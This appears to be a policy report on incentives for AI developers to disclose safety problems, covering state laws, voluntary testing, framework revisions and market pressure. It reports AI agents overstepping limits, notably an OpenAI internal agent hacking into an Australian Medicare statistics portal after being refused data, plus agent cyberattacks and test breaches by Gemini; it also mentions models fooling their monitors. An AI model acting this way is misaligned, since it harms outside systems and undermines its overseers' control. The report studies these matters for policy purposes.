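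California therefore depends heavily on employees to expose what companies leave out. SB 53 bans retaliation against an employee who warns the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. For example, if a dismissed employee shows that the warning contributed to the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

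These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors, but legislators removed them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An engineer outside the safety team can still use older state law to report a violation of SB 53, but that may not help if the engineer has found a dangerous model whose developer has broken no rule.

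### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The largest enforcement action since October relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The complaint's title page cites the laws behind those two claims but not SB 53, although California's unfair competition law also covers breaches of other laws.

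Much of the case is about the state's claim that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responds that it has worked extensively and transparently to address the problem, and that the state has singled it out over a challenge every major developer faces. No court has ruled on the allegations.

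IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated 80 such events as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe a total of 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total could be far larger. Like Larkfield, OpenAI has no easy way to look up its likely fine.

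The figure of 80 should interest other developers because it came from OpenAI and the Attorney General then used it in public, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". It isn't clear whether OpenAI volunteered the number, because the state had served the company with a subpoena, a legal order to provide information, at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

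Telling the state as little as possible, as a cautious lawyer might advise, can also lead to trouble, at least after a victim has made an incident public. California complains that OpenAI has not answered the state's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Testing by invitation

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, examine their models before and after release. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, pointed out that the full agreement was not public and that the announcement named no consequences for ignoring a bad result. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers never released, according to The Next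 Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*.

Any of the five companies can withdraw at any time. The centre cannot demand a model or delay a launch. A developer that found a dangerous ability in its model could legally withhold the model from the centre and release it anyway.

In August 2026 the White House decided not to publish its updated framework for voluntary testing. Londoño (2026) objects to this decision in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He accepts that officials should keep secret any details that would help attackers. But he argues that outsiders also won't learn which companies take part, what the criteria are, who the evaluators are or what they found. Without this information, they can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its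 developer had connections in the government.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models by agreement. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House asked the two companies in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the report when Kelly wrote, and both had already launched the models on 22 September. If the report is right, British officials can lose early access to a model at another government's request.

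The White House accord of 29 September covers more than testing but is no easier to enforce. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes promises about internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, according to NDTV Profit, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the September meeting between executives and President Trump as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight.

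### Is voluntary testing worth having?

The best argument for voluntary testing is the access it gives. The US centre often receives versions of developers' models without safeguards, which SB 53 doesn't entitle California to see. Government testers can also draw on expertise in weapons and cyberattacks that a company may lack. The agreements also came quickly, covering five leading developers within two years, while Congress had passed no general law on dangerous AI behaviour.

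A developer may also be more candid with testers who can't fine it. In Larkfield's case, the centre could find the 70% itself, so it would matter less whether Larkfield had reported it.

The main weakness is that testers see only what a developer gives them. They may learn a lot about a model that is about to launch but nothing about an accident with an internal one. Secrecy makes this worse because, under an unpublished framework, only officials can treat a developer's refusal of a test as a bad sign. If the public knew which developers had refused, customers and investors could do the same, as the theory of unraveling predicts.

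Developers also can't easily predict what a bad result would lead to. The centre can't block a release, but other parts of the government have acted against AI companies. Londoño mentions export controls on Anthropic's models. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to allow some military uses, not for failing a safety test. A developer deciding whether to share a dangerous result has to allow for reactions like these, and the criteria are secret.

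The Next Web suggests that companies take part mainly to avoid compulsory rules. If so, their cooperation may fade when legislation looks unlikely. The administration's preference for light regulation makes the threat of such rules less credible.

### Lies, silence and the chance of being caught

SB 53 punishes false statements. It also punishes failure to disclose, but only for the documents and incidents it lists. The RAISE Act will do the same, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer for failing to report a serious incident, for ignoring a request for information, or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. An answer would be incomplete if the Commission had asked for all of a developer's tests and the developer handed over nine of the twelve it ran.

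The testing agreements and the accord set no penalties for lying or staying silent, though general laws still cover some lies. It is a federal crime to knowingly mislead a US agency about something important, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about safety. A developer that tells the testing centre nothing therefore runs much less legal risk than one that tells it something false.

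Nobody has measured how often any of these regimes would catch a developer that doesn't disclose its test results, so the first column below is a judgement based on officials' powers.

| | Chance of finding a hidden problem | Maximum fine for silence | Cost of reporting | Reporting discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Low, unless a victim or employee comes forward | $1 million | Moderate: confidential, but usable in a lawsuit | None |
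| RAISE Act | Unknown until the new office starts work | $1 million, then $3 million | Moderate, with little time to prepare | No fixed discount; fines depend on severity |
| EU AI Act | Moderate, if the AI Office uses its powers | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Possibly high: the Commission can restrict or recall a model | None fixed; code commitments count |
| US and UK testing | High for abilities of models they receive, low otherwise | None | Unpredictable in the US | Not applicable |
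| White House accord | Depends on the auditors | None | Low | Not applicable |

None of these regimes gives a developer a strong financial reason to disclose a dangerous experiment on an internal model. The EU's fine is large enough to matter, but EU rules may not apply to such a model.

### Bills and proposals

Some legislators want to close this gap. Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would make companies report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Another Senate proposal would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. Reuters also mentions a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

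California may go further on its own. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards, ongoing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

The federal reporting bill would do the most for voluntary disclosure. It would require developers to report certain warning signs, and it could create a penalty that regulators could reduce for developers who disclose voluntarily. However, developers can report only the warning signs they notice.

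## What have AI developers disclosed in practice?

AI developers have published some bad test results, and OpenAI reported a break-in that its victim had not noticed. But developers often leave out details that readers need to check their results, and they are readier to announce that they have strengthened a safety promise than that they have weakened one. They also choose when to report an accident. OpenAI waited about four weeks before telling an Australian agency that one of its agents had broken into a government portal.

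### Reports on chemical and biological tests

Bowen and colleagues reviewed leading companies' safety disclosures in March 2025 and found that the companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards. The companies also used different methods and often described their results too vaguely to guide policy.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has since given developers a common checklist for reports on tests that use chemical and biological question sets. Its 28 criteria include whether a report gives the number of questions, the safeguards active during the test and the scores of human experts. The checklist was written in consultation with 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. It rates the report rather than the test, so a developer could score well by carefully describing a poor test. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish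 that body's statement instead.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports that developers had published earlier that year, before the standard existed. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then settled disagreements and invited the developers to object. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

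| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | The best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, so each developer could improve considerably by copying its rivals. No report met the other seven. None included an example question, specified what finding would disprove its conclusions, or fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities. The last omission is serious because the methods testers use to draw out those abilities can change a score substantially, as they did for Larkfield, the invented developer.

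An accurate test result can mislead readers if the report leaves out a detail. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a test of virology skills, the same as its predecessor o1, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The company that designed the test later ran a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The designer published its recommended method after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But a reader of that report would have concluded that o3 had not improved on o1.

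Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison, the model outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But for one of these tests, the humans had taken a harder version.

Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, so most reports at the time were probably worse. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. Their findings concern models from 2025, and developers may have improved their reports since.

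### What developers promise to publish

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if its commitment could hardly be better. One researcher scored each section and others reviewed the scores.

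The twelve companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers set an ambitious standard, so the differences between companies are more informative than the low scores. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would score 54%.

Scores for transparency about test results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it promised public summaries and said it would notify the government if a model needed more than its basic protections. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it only aimed to inform governments about models that posed a material risk to public safety and did not commit to publishing results. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

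These scores measure what developers promised, which can differ from what they do. Google DeepMind published its chemical and biological test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without having committed to do so. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI's draft framework had included specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking, and the final framework, released a month after the model, left the limits out.

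Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a process existed, not how good it was, and had to make many subjective judgements. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the scored version of its framework.

### Changing the promises quietly

Changes to a framework can affect whether a test result counts as bad. Larkfield's model scored 70% on dangerous chemistry questions, above the company's threshold of 60%. If Larkfield raised the threshold to 75%, the same result would look acceptable. A reader who saw only the new framework would not know that the threshold had changed.

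Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often developers explain such changes. The study compares successive versions of the frameworks, tracing 710 commitments through 12 revisions. A change is material if it alters any of the following:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold that triggers it
- who has to act
- how firmly the developer commits
- what the developer will disclose
- what happens as a result.

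Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn of each change and its direction. Suppose Larkfield's account said it had "updated its capability thresholds". That would be a partial announcement, because readers would know that the thresholds had changed but not that they had become looser.

Developers published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. The other four, all by xAI, had none. The eight revisions with accounts contained 392 material changes. Developers did not announce 118 of these changes (30%) and only partially announced another 134, so 252 (64%) were not fully announced.

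Developers weakened, removed or moved 75% of the existing commitments that changed materially. They also added 173 new commitments, and additions and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumber the rest, so the frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall. Developers did not fully announce 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. For example, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework used doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research. A later version mentioned only "historical rates", but the company announced that it had sharpened its definitions.

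This looks like the selective disclosure that economic theory predicts, but Zhu doesn't claim that developers intended it. The staff who write these accounts may simply be keener to describe the measures they have added. Developers also don't hide the changes completely, since anyone with both versions can compare them. If this is a tactic, it resembles the use of long strings of numbers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment, which receivers could add up but often got wrong.

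Anthropic published marked-up comparisons that show every change for five of its seven revisions. Zhu left these five out of the 64%, so the figure is less favorable to Anthropic than an average over all revisions would be. But Anthropic did not publish a comparison for its largest revision, in February 2026, which contained 86 material changes. It fully announced only 28 of them.

Zhu was the only human to classify the changes. AI models made the first pass and repeated it as a check. Two other models classified a sample of the changes. Their results largely matched Zhu's on what had changed, but less so on whether the developer had announced it fully or only partly. The two models classified 52% and 55% of the sample as unannounced, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the broad pattern probably holds.

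California law now requires developers to justify material changes, and the EU's code requires them to explain how and why a framework changed. Zhu argues that developers can satisfy both with general statements, and proposes requiring them to list every change and its direction. Developers were silent about 60% of changes in revisions before 2026 and 67% afterwards. So few revisions provide only weak evidence of the laws' effect, but they show no reduction in silence so far.

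### Thirty-one results from 857 releases

The lowest disclosure rate in any of these surveys is for Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those 31 had results available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

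Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or substantive conclusion about a named model, on matters such as harmful answers, refusals, privacy or dangerous abilities. They did not count general statements. DeepSeek, for instance, says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but readers can't learn from this how any particular model performed.

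The 3.6% depends heavily on what counts as a release. SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's results toward its other sizes and versions. If a developer released one model in ten sizes and published results only for the largest, its disclosure rate would be 10%, although the public would know something about the whole family. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking the companies by their rates, because they name and divide their models differently. The sample also includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, when few people expected developers to publish such results.

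The firm gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the count cannot show how far Chinese companies are behind. It does support the narrower conclusion that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering hacking, biological risks and loss of control.

Chinese officials may know more about the safety of Chinese models than the public does. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests in which a state-affiliated research academy found high risks in Chinese models. The academy released results for 15 models from three companies in July 2025, but it has anonymised most of its published results. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, Chinese companies are also required to report incidents.

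Leading American developers share unpublished details of their tests with government institutes, so a regulator may know more than appears in a thin public report. A developer may also have run a test without reporting it. When a developer is silent about a test, the regulator at least knows what it has received in private, while customers and investors don't.

### What developers say about internal models

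Published test results mostly concern models that customers can use. Developers have disclosed only a few facts about the models they use for their own research. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its Codex model to monitor and debug training runs. Anthropic has said that staff widely used its Mythos model before release, and that one version of it made them about four times as productive on average.

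Charnock and colleagues propose a fuller account of what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. Besides the questions about autonomy and human review described earlier, they would ask whether the developer has tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it, and which uses are forbidden, such as letting a model change its own weights. Developers would report scores on a few tests of AI research ability at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

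Outsiders could find faults that the developer had missed. A researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

Disclosure could also do harm. A developer that revealed it was moving most of its computing power to internal research would alert its competitors and might encourage them to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers delay some announcements and keep sensitive details for regulators or trusted third parties. They admit that this can't remove one of developers' main worries, that the regulator itself may dislike what it learns. They argue that developers benefit anyway because they can fix problems before they become serious. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers wouldn't have noticed and fixed the problems without reporting.

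### The agent in the Medicare portal

Australians learned about one of OpenAI's internal agents because it broke into a government website. The agent, which lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, was researching medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released on 23 November 2026.

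| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency tells the national cybersecurity authorities | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister announces the break-in | 24 September | 97 |

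(Some reports date the break-in to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.)

For up to 54 of the 83 days before its email, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It found out by reviewing billions of past test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Better monitoring would have shortened this period, but a stronger incentive to disclose would not have helped directly. OpenAI then chose to wait at least 29 days before sending the email. If a 15-day deadline like California's had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August.

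OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but should have shared its early findings sooner, according to a blog post summarising the company's statement, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Wanting to finish the investigation is a reasonable explanation for some delay, since an early report can be wrong. The delay is also consistent with Peng Sun's remark that even a short delay helps a firm economically.

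OpenAI emailed its notification of the incident to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody saw it for a day and a half. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learned of the incident only nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The government is partly to blame for the delay, but a developer that wanted officials to act quickly could have contacted its regulator or telephoned someone senior.

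Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that he had told its chief executive so, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

### Disclosures by Anthropic and Google

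Models from two other developers broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to a brief mention in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian-language news site bzh.life. Google confirmed the incident after the press reported it. In July, Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models.

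Google's confirmation is little evidence of its willingness to disclose, because by then it could no longer keep the incident secret by staying silent. OpenAI was in a similar position when it admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's disclosure is somewhat better evidence of openness, but the Hugging Face incident was also in July, when any developer with a similar accident had reason to expect questions.

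The Medicare case fits this explanation less well. Services Australia had apparently noticed nothing in the 12 weeks before the email, so it probably would not have discovered the break-in by itself. OpenAI may still have feared that employees, or outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, would reveal it. Being caught concealing this break-in would also have been far more embarrassing after the first one.

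### Good news, likely discovery or candour at a cost?

Anthropic published unfavorable findings about its own model, Claude Opus 4. It put the model in its stricter safety category because the model might help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Anthropic also published 25 pages on the safeguards it had added. Another developer in the same comparison released a 22-page technical report that contained nothing on safety evaluations.

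Outsiders would have struggled to establish that result because they could test only the version with safeguards. Publishing it also exposed Anthropic to criticism and gave people a standard for judging its safeguards, so it is one of the clearer examples of a disclosure that could hurt the developer. But disclosing a dangerous ability can also be good advertising. Some customers want a model that is good at hacking, for example, and Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed before releasing Mythos that the model was much better at it.

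DeepSeek has published evidence that its model is easy to misuse, which reduces the model's commercial appeal. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's technical papers report that users could get round its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek says a separate control system solves the problem, but the newsletter's researchers still got dangerous instructions from its website. DeepSeek had less to gain by hiding this weakness because outsiders can measure it by trying to get round the safeguards. Lingua Sinica also describes the figure as buried in the papers, which would have limited the harm to DeepSeek from publishing it.

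The cases fit the theory of likely discovery fairly well. Developers have admitted accidents that others had already exposed and weaknesses that others could measure. Claude Opus 4 and the Medicare break-in are the main exceptions. The surveys suggest that developers often omit details rather than withhold whole results. They may publish an awkward finding but leave out the human comparison, or announce a revised framework without mentioning every promise they have weakened.

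These cases can't show how often developers hide bad results, because outsiders can't count the results that stay hidden. If developers have published ten bad results, the total could be 12 or 200. Kim and Lyon used fuel records to check electricity companies' claims, but outsiders have no comparable records for AI safety tests. The EU's AI Office could at least check for unannounced changes to safety frameworks, since companies that sign the code must send the office every update.

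The reaction to OpenAI's email may affect what developers report next. Officials thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, so avoiding a fine was probably not the main reason to come forward. As a hypothetical example, if there is no fine, a quiet report costs a developer $2 million, and discovery by someone else would cost $40 million, then reporting pays when the chance of discovery is above 5%. If developers expect a public rebuke and a government inquiry to raise the cost of reporting to $10 million, it pays only when that chance is above 25%.

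Australian ministers can reduce this effect by making clear that their main complaint is the delay. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report had failed on all three. If a developer expects the same rebuke whenever it reports, it has a reason to wait and hope that nobody notices. Expecting much milder treatment for calling the right official within two days would give it a reason to report quickly.

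## Can reputation and markets keep safety claims honest?

Reputation can keep a developer honest if outsiders are likely to discover a false claim and the developer has a lot of future business to lose. Customers, insurers and investors can add to the pressure. But they mainly care about their own losses, and many of the people a dangerous model could harm have no dealings with its developer.

### What a lie costs

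*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) finds that the prospect of repeat business is enough to make a firm keep its promises only if the price is far enough above cost that the firm would lose more in future profits than it would gain by cheating.

In a simple version of this idea, a developer gains *G* from one false safety claim. With probability *q*, outsiders expose the lie, and the developer then loses a profit of *π* in every later year. It values a profit next year at *δ* times the same profit today, so its future profits are worth *δπ* + *δ*²*π* + *δ*³*π* and so on, which adds up to *δπ*/(1 − *δ*). The developer stays honest if

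*G* ≤ *qδπ*/(1 − *δ*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the annual profit is $10 million and *δ* is 0.9. The future profits are then worth $90 million today.

| Chance of exposure | Largest gain the developer would give up to stay honest |
|---|---|
| 50% | $45 million |
| 10% | $9 million |
| 2% | $1.8 million |

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer whose model scored 70% on dangerous chemistry questions, might win a contract worth $5 million by claiming the score was 45%. It would report the true score if the chance of being caught were 10%, but not if it were 2%.

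The table assumes every customer leaves for good. If the developer lost only a third of its business after exposure, each limit would fall by two-thirds. Customers may also forgive an omission more easily than a lie, so reputation probably does less to stop a developer from hiding a result than from inventing one.

Competition can weaken reputation too. If rivals drove the annual profit down from $10 million to $2 million, the limit at a 10% chance of exposure would fall from $9 million to $1.8 million. Klein and Leffler therefore conclude that customers generally have to pay more than the fully competitive price to get a firm to keep its word. Their theory also explains why firms spend money on things they can't easily sell, such as a brand. A developer that has spent $50 million advertising its name loses the benefit if customers stop trusting it, so the spending is a sign that it plans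 to behave well.

Reputation works best for faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives wrong answers. Customers are much less likely to discover a test result that the developer kept to itself. Auditors with access to the evidence and employees who talk to journalists can make exposure more likely.

### Who can put pressure on a developer?

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence can supplement regulation. It doesn't claim that markets alone can protect society. The table leaves out auditors and adds ordinary customers.

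| | What they need to know | Whose losses they count |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | How products compare on faults that affect them | Their own |
| Insurers | How often accidents happen, what they cost and which safeguards help | Claims their policies cover |
| Investors | How safety problems could affect profits | Their own |
| Large buyers | Whether a product meets their specification | Their own, though governments may also count harm to the public |

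### Customers and comparable grades

Restaurant hygiene grades provide some evidence that customers respond to safety information. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores then rose and that demand became more sensitive to hygiene.

They also found fewer hospital admissions for food-borne illness, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result did not hold up with better data and methods. The original study is therefore better evidence that grades affect customers and restaurants than that they prevent illness.

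AI customers have nothing as convenient as the Los Angeles restaurant grades, which public inspectors assigned on a common scale. AI developers largely choose their own tests and report the results themselves. Diners also have a direct interest in food safety because they eat the food, whereas AI customers may be unaffected by some of a model's risks. A travel agency that uses Larkfield's model to answer customers has good reason to care whether the model invents refund policies, but little reason to care whether it can help someone make a toxic chemical.

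Some customers may not need to care about safety. According to Tomei and colleagues, AI providers have kept up sales by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses. As with Grossman's warranties, customers who expect compensation have less reason to ask how safe the product is.

### What insurers can see

An insurer can reward precautions by charging less. Suppose a policy covers accidents up to $50 million. With good safeguards, a developer has a 2% chance each year of claiming the full amount, and without them it has a 6% chance. Expected claims are $1 million a year with the safeguards and $3 million without them, so the insurer can offer a discount of up to $2 million a year for having them. A developer that can put them in place for $1.5 million a year then has a reason to do so. If the insurer can't check the safeguards, it has to charge every developer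 the same, and developers lose this incentive.

Tomei and colleagues give cyber insurance as a precedent, since insurers charge less for good security and may refuse to cover companies without it. They also describe how higher premiums led owners of commercial buildings to replace roofs. But some of the owners' other responses, such as accepting higher deductibles, did nothing to prevent damage and only left the owners paying more of the cost themselves.

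Insurers will find AI harder to price. Tomei and colleagues point out that AI systems are opaque, that the law on who pays for AI accidents is uncertain, and that many companies rely on the same few models. Relying on the same models can make a manageable insurance business dangerous. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year. If all the customers use one model, and any failure hits them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years but owes $1 billion about once a century.

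Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds could help. Investors in such a bond lose their money if a specified disaster happens, and the insurer uses that money to pay claims. The bonds spread the cost of a disaster among more people, but they prevent one only if their price gives the developer a reason to be more careful. They can also pay out too little or too much if the event that triggers payment doesn't match the actual losses.

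### Do investors want to know?

Before investing, large investors carry out due diligence, which can include examining a company's technology, legal risks and safety practices. Tomei and colleagues represent an investor's view of a project as

risk-adjusted value = *E* − *λσ*

where *E* is the expected profit, *σ* is how much the profit could vary (its standard deviation), and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes risk. Suppose a project has an expected profit of $20 million and a standard deviation of $10 million. An investor with a *λ* of 1 values it at $10 million. If due diligence turned up a safety problem that raised the standard deviation to $16 million, the value would fall to $4 million. The developer would then have a reason to fix the problem, or to hide it.

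The paper also assumes that *λ* changes exponentially with the information investors lack, rising if ignorance makes them too cautious and falling if it makes them too bold. In one illustrative case, ignorance raises *λ* from 1 to 1.65 and cuts the project's value from $10 million to $3.5 million. In the opposite case, it lowers *λ* to 0.61 and raises the value to $13.9 million. The developer would gain by telling investors more in the first case and by withholding information in the second. That incentive to withhold is a serious problem during a boom, when Tomei and colleagues expect investors to underestimate risk.

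Tomei and colleagues use the 2010 BP oil spill as an example of investor pressure. The spill cost BP $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements, and the company's market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%. They say investors then pushed BP to disclose more about its risks. This suggests that investors care about a disaster after it has cost them money. Evidence that they had demanded safer drilling before the spill would be more relevant to AI.

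Investors have enough money to matter, but nobody has shown that they would move it into responsible AI. Tomei and colleagues add up about $33 trillion held by hedge funds, private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds, and calculate that 1% of it would provide $330 billion for responsible AI. They acknowledge that inconsistent measures have let companies exaggerate their environmental records to attract sustainable funds, and warn of similar "safety washing" in AI.

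Even an investor that discovers a danger may do little to inform the public. It may have learned about the danger in confidence, and publicity could reduce the value of the shares it holds.

### The power of large buyers

A large buyer can refuse to sign a contract until it sees the evidence. It can also employ experts, specify the tests and demand access to the product, none of which an ordinary customer can easily do. Tomei and colleagues cite the US military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion. Its suppliers have to meet one of three levels of cybersecurity, depending on the work, and verify that they comply. Tomei and colleagues also credit NASA's strict requirements for the Apollo programme with making aerospace technology more reliable.

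These standards can keep out small companies that can't afford to comply. They may also fit AI badly if they rely on comparison with older products. Tomei and colleagues point to a US process that gives medical devices quicker approval if they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If a developer showed that an AI model resembles its predecessor, regulators would learn little about the new abilities that make the model dangerous.

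Government buyers may also want something other than safety. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to allow some military uses. Other developers might conclude that pleasing the customer matters more than keeping their restrictions.

### A common format

Insurers, investors and buyers all need information they can compare, so Tomei and colleagues propose standard disclosures. Developers would report, for example, how much computing power they use for safety work each quarter, how they want a model to behave, and the scale and results of their attempts to make it misbehave. They suggest asking less of small companies, citing research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs could turn a start-up's 13% profit margin into a 7% loss.

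A common format would make selective reporting harder. If the form asked for scores from both before and after safeguards, Larkfield could no longer choose which to report. But it could still report a false number or the result of a weak test, so the proposal depends on somebody checking the answers.

Some of the proposed measures are also only loosely related to danger. The list includes the energy efficiency of data centres, and its definition of risk covers any uncertainty that matters to the market, whether or not it could cause harm. That may be useful to an investor, but a regulator worried about weapons would need a different list.

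### Competition between AI users

The best-developed economic model of these incentives is about ordinary errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. An agency loses money or reputation when its chatbot makes such an error, but the provider does not.

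The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm then decides how much training to add for its own version of the model, and the firms compete for customers. More training makes accidents rarer, but each extra unit helps less than the last.

Firms do less safety training when the provider does more. Suppose each firm wants 100 units of safety training, measured by how useful the training is to that firm. If the provider supplies 60, the firm adds 40, and if the provider supplies 80, the firm adds 20. Customers notice a difference only if the provider supplies more than 100.

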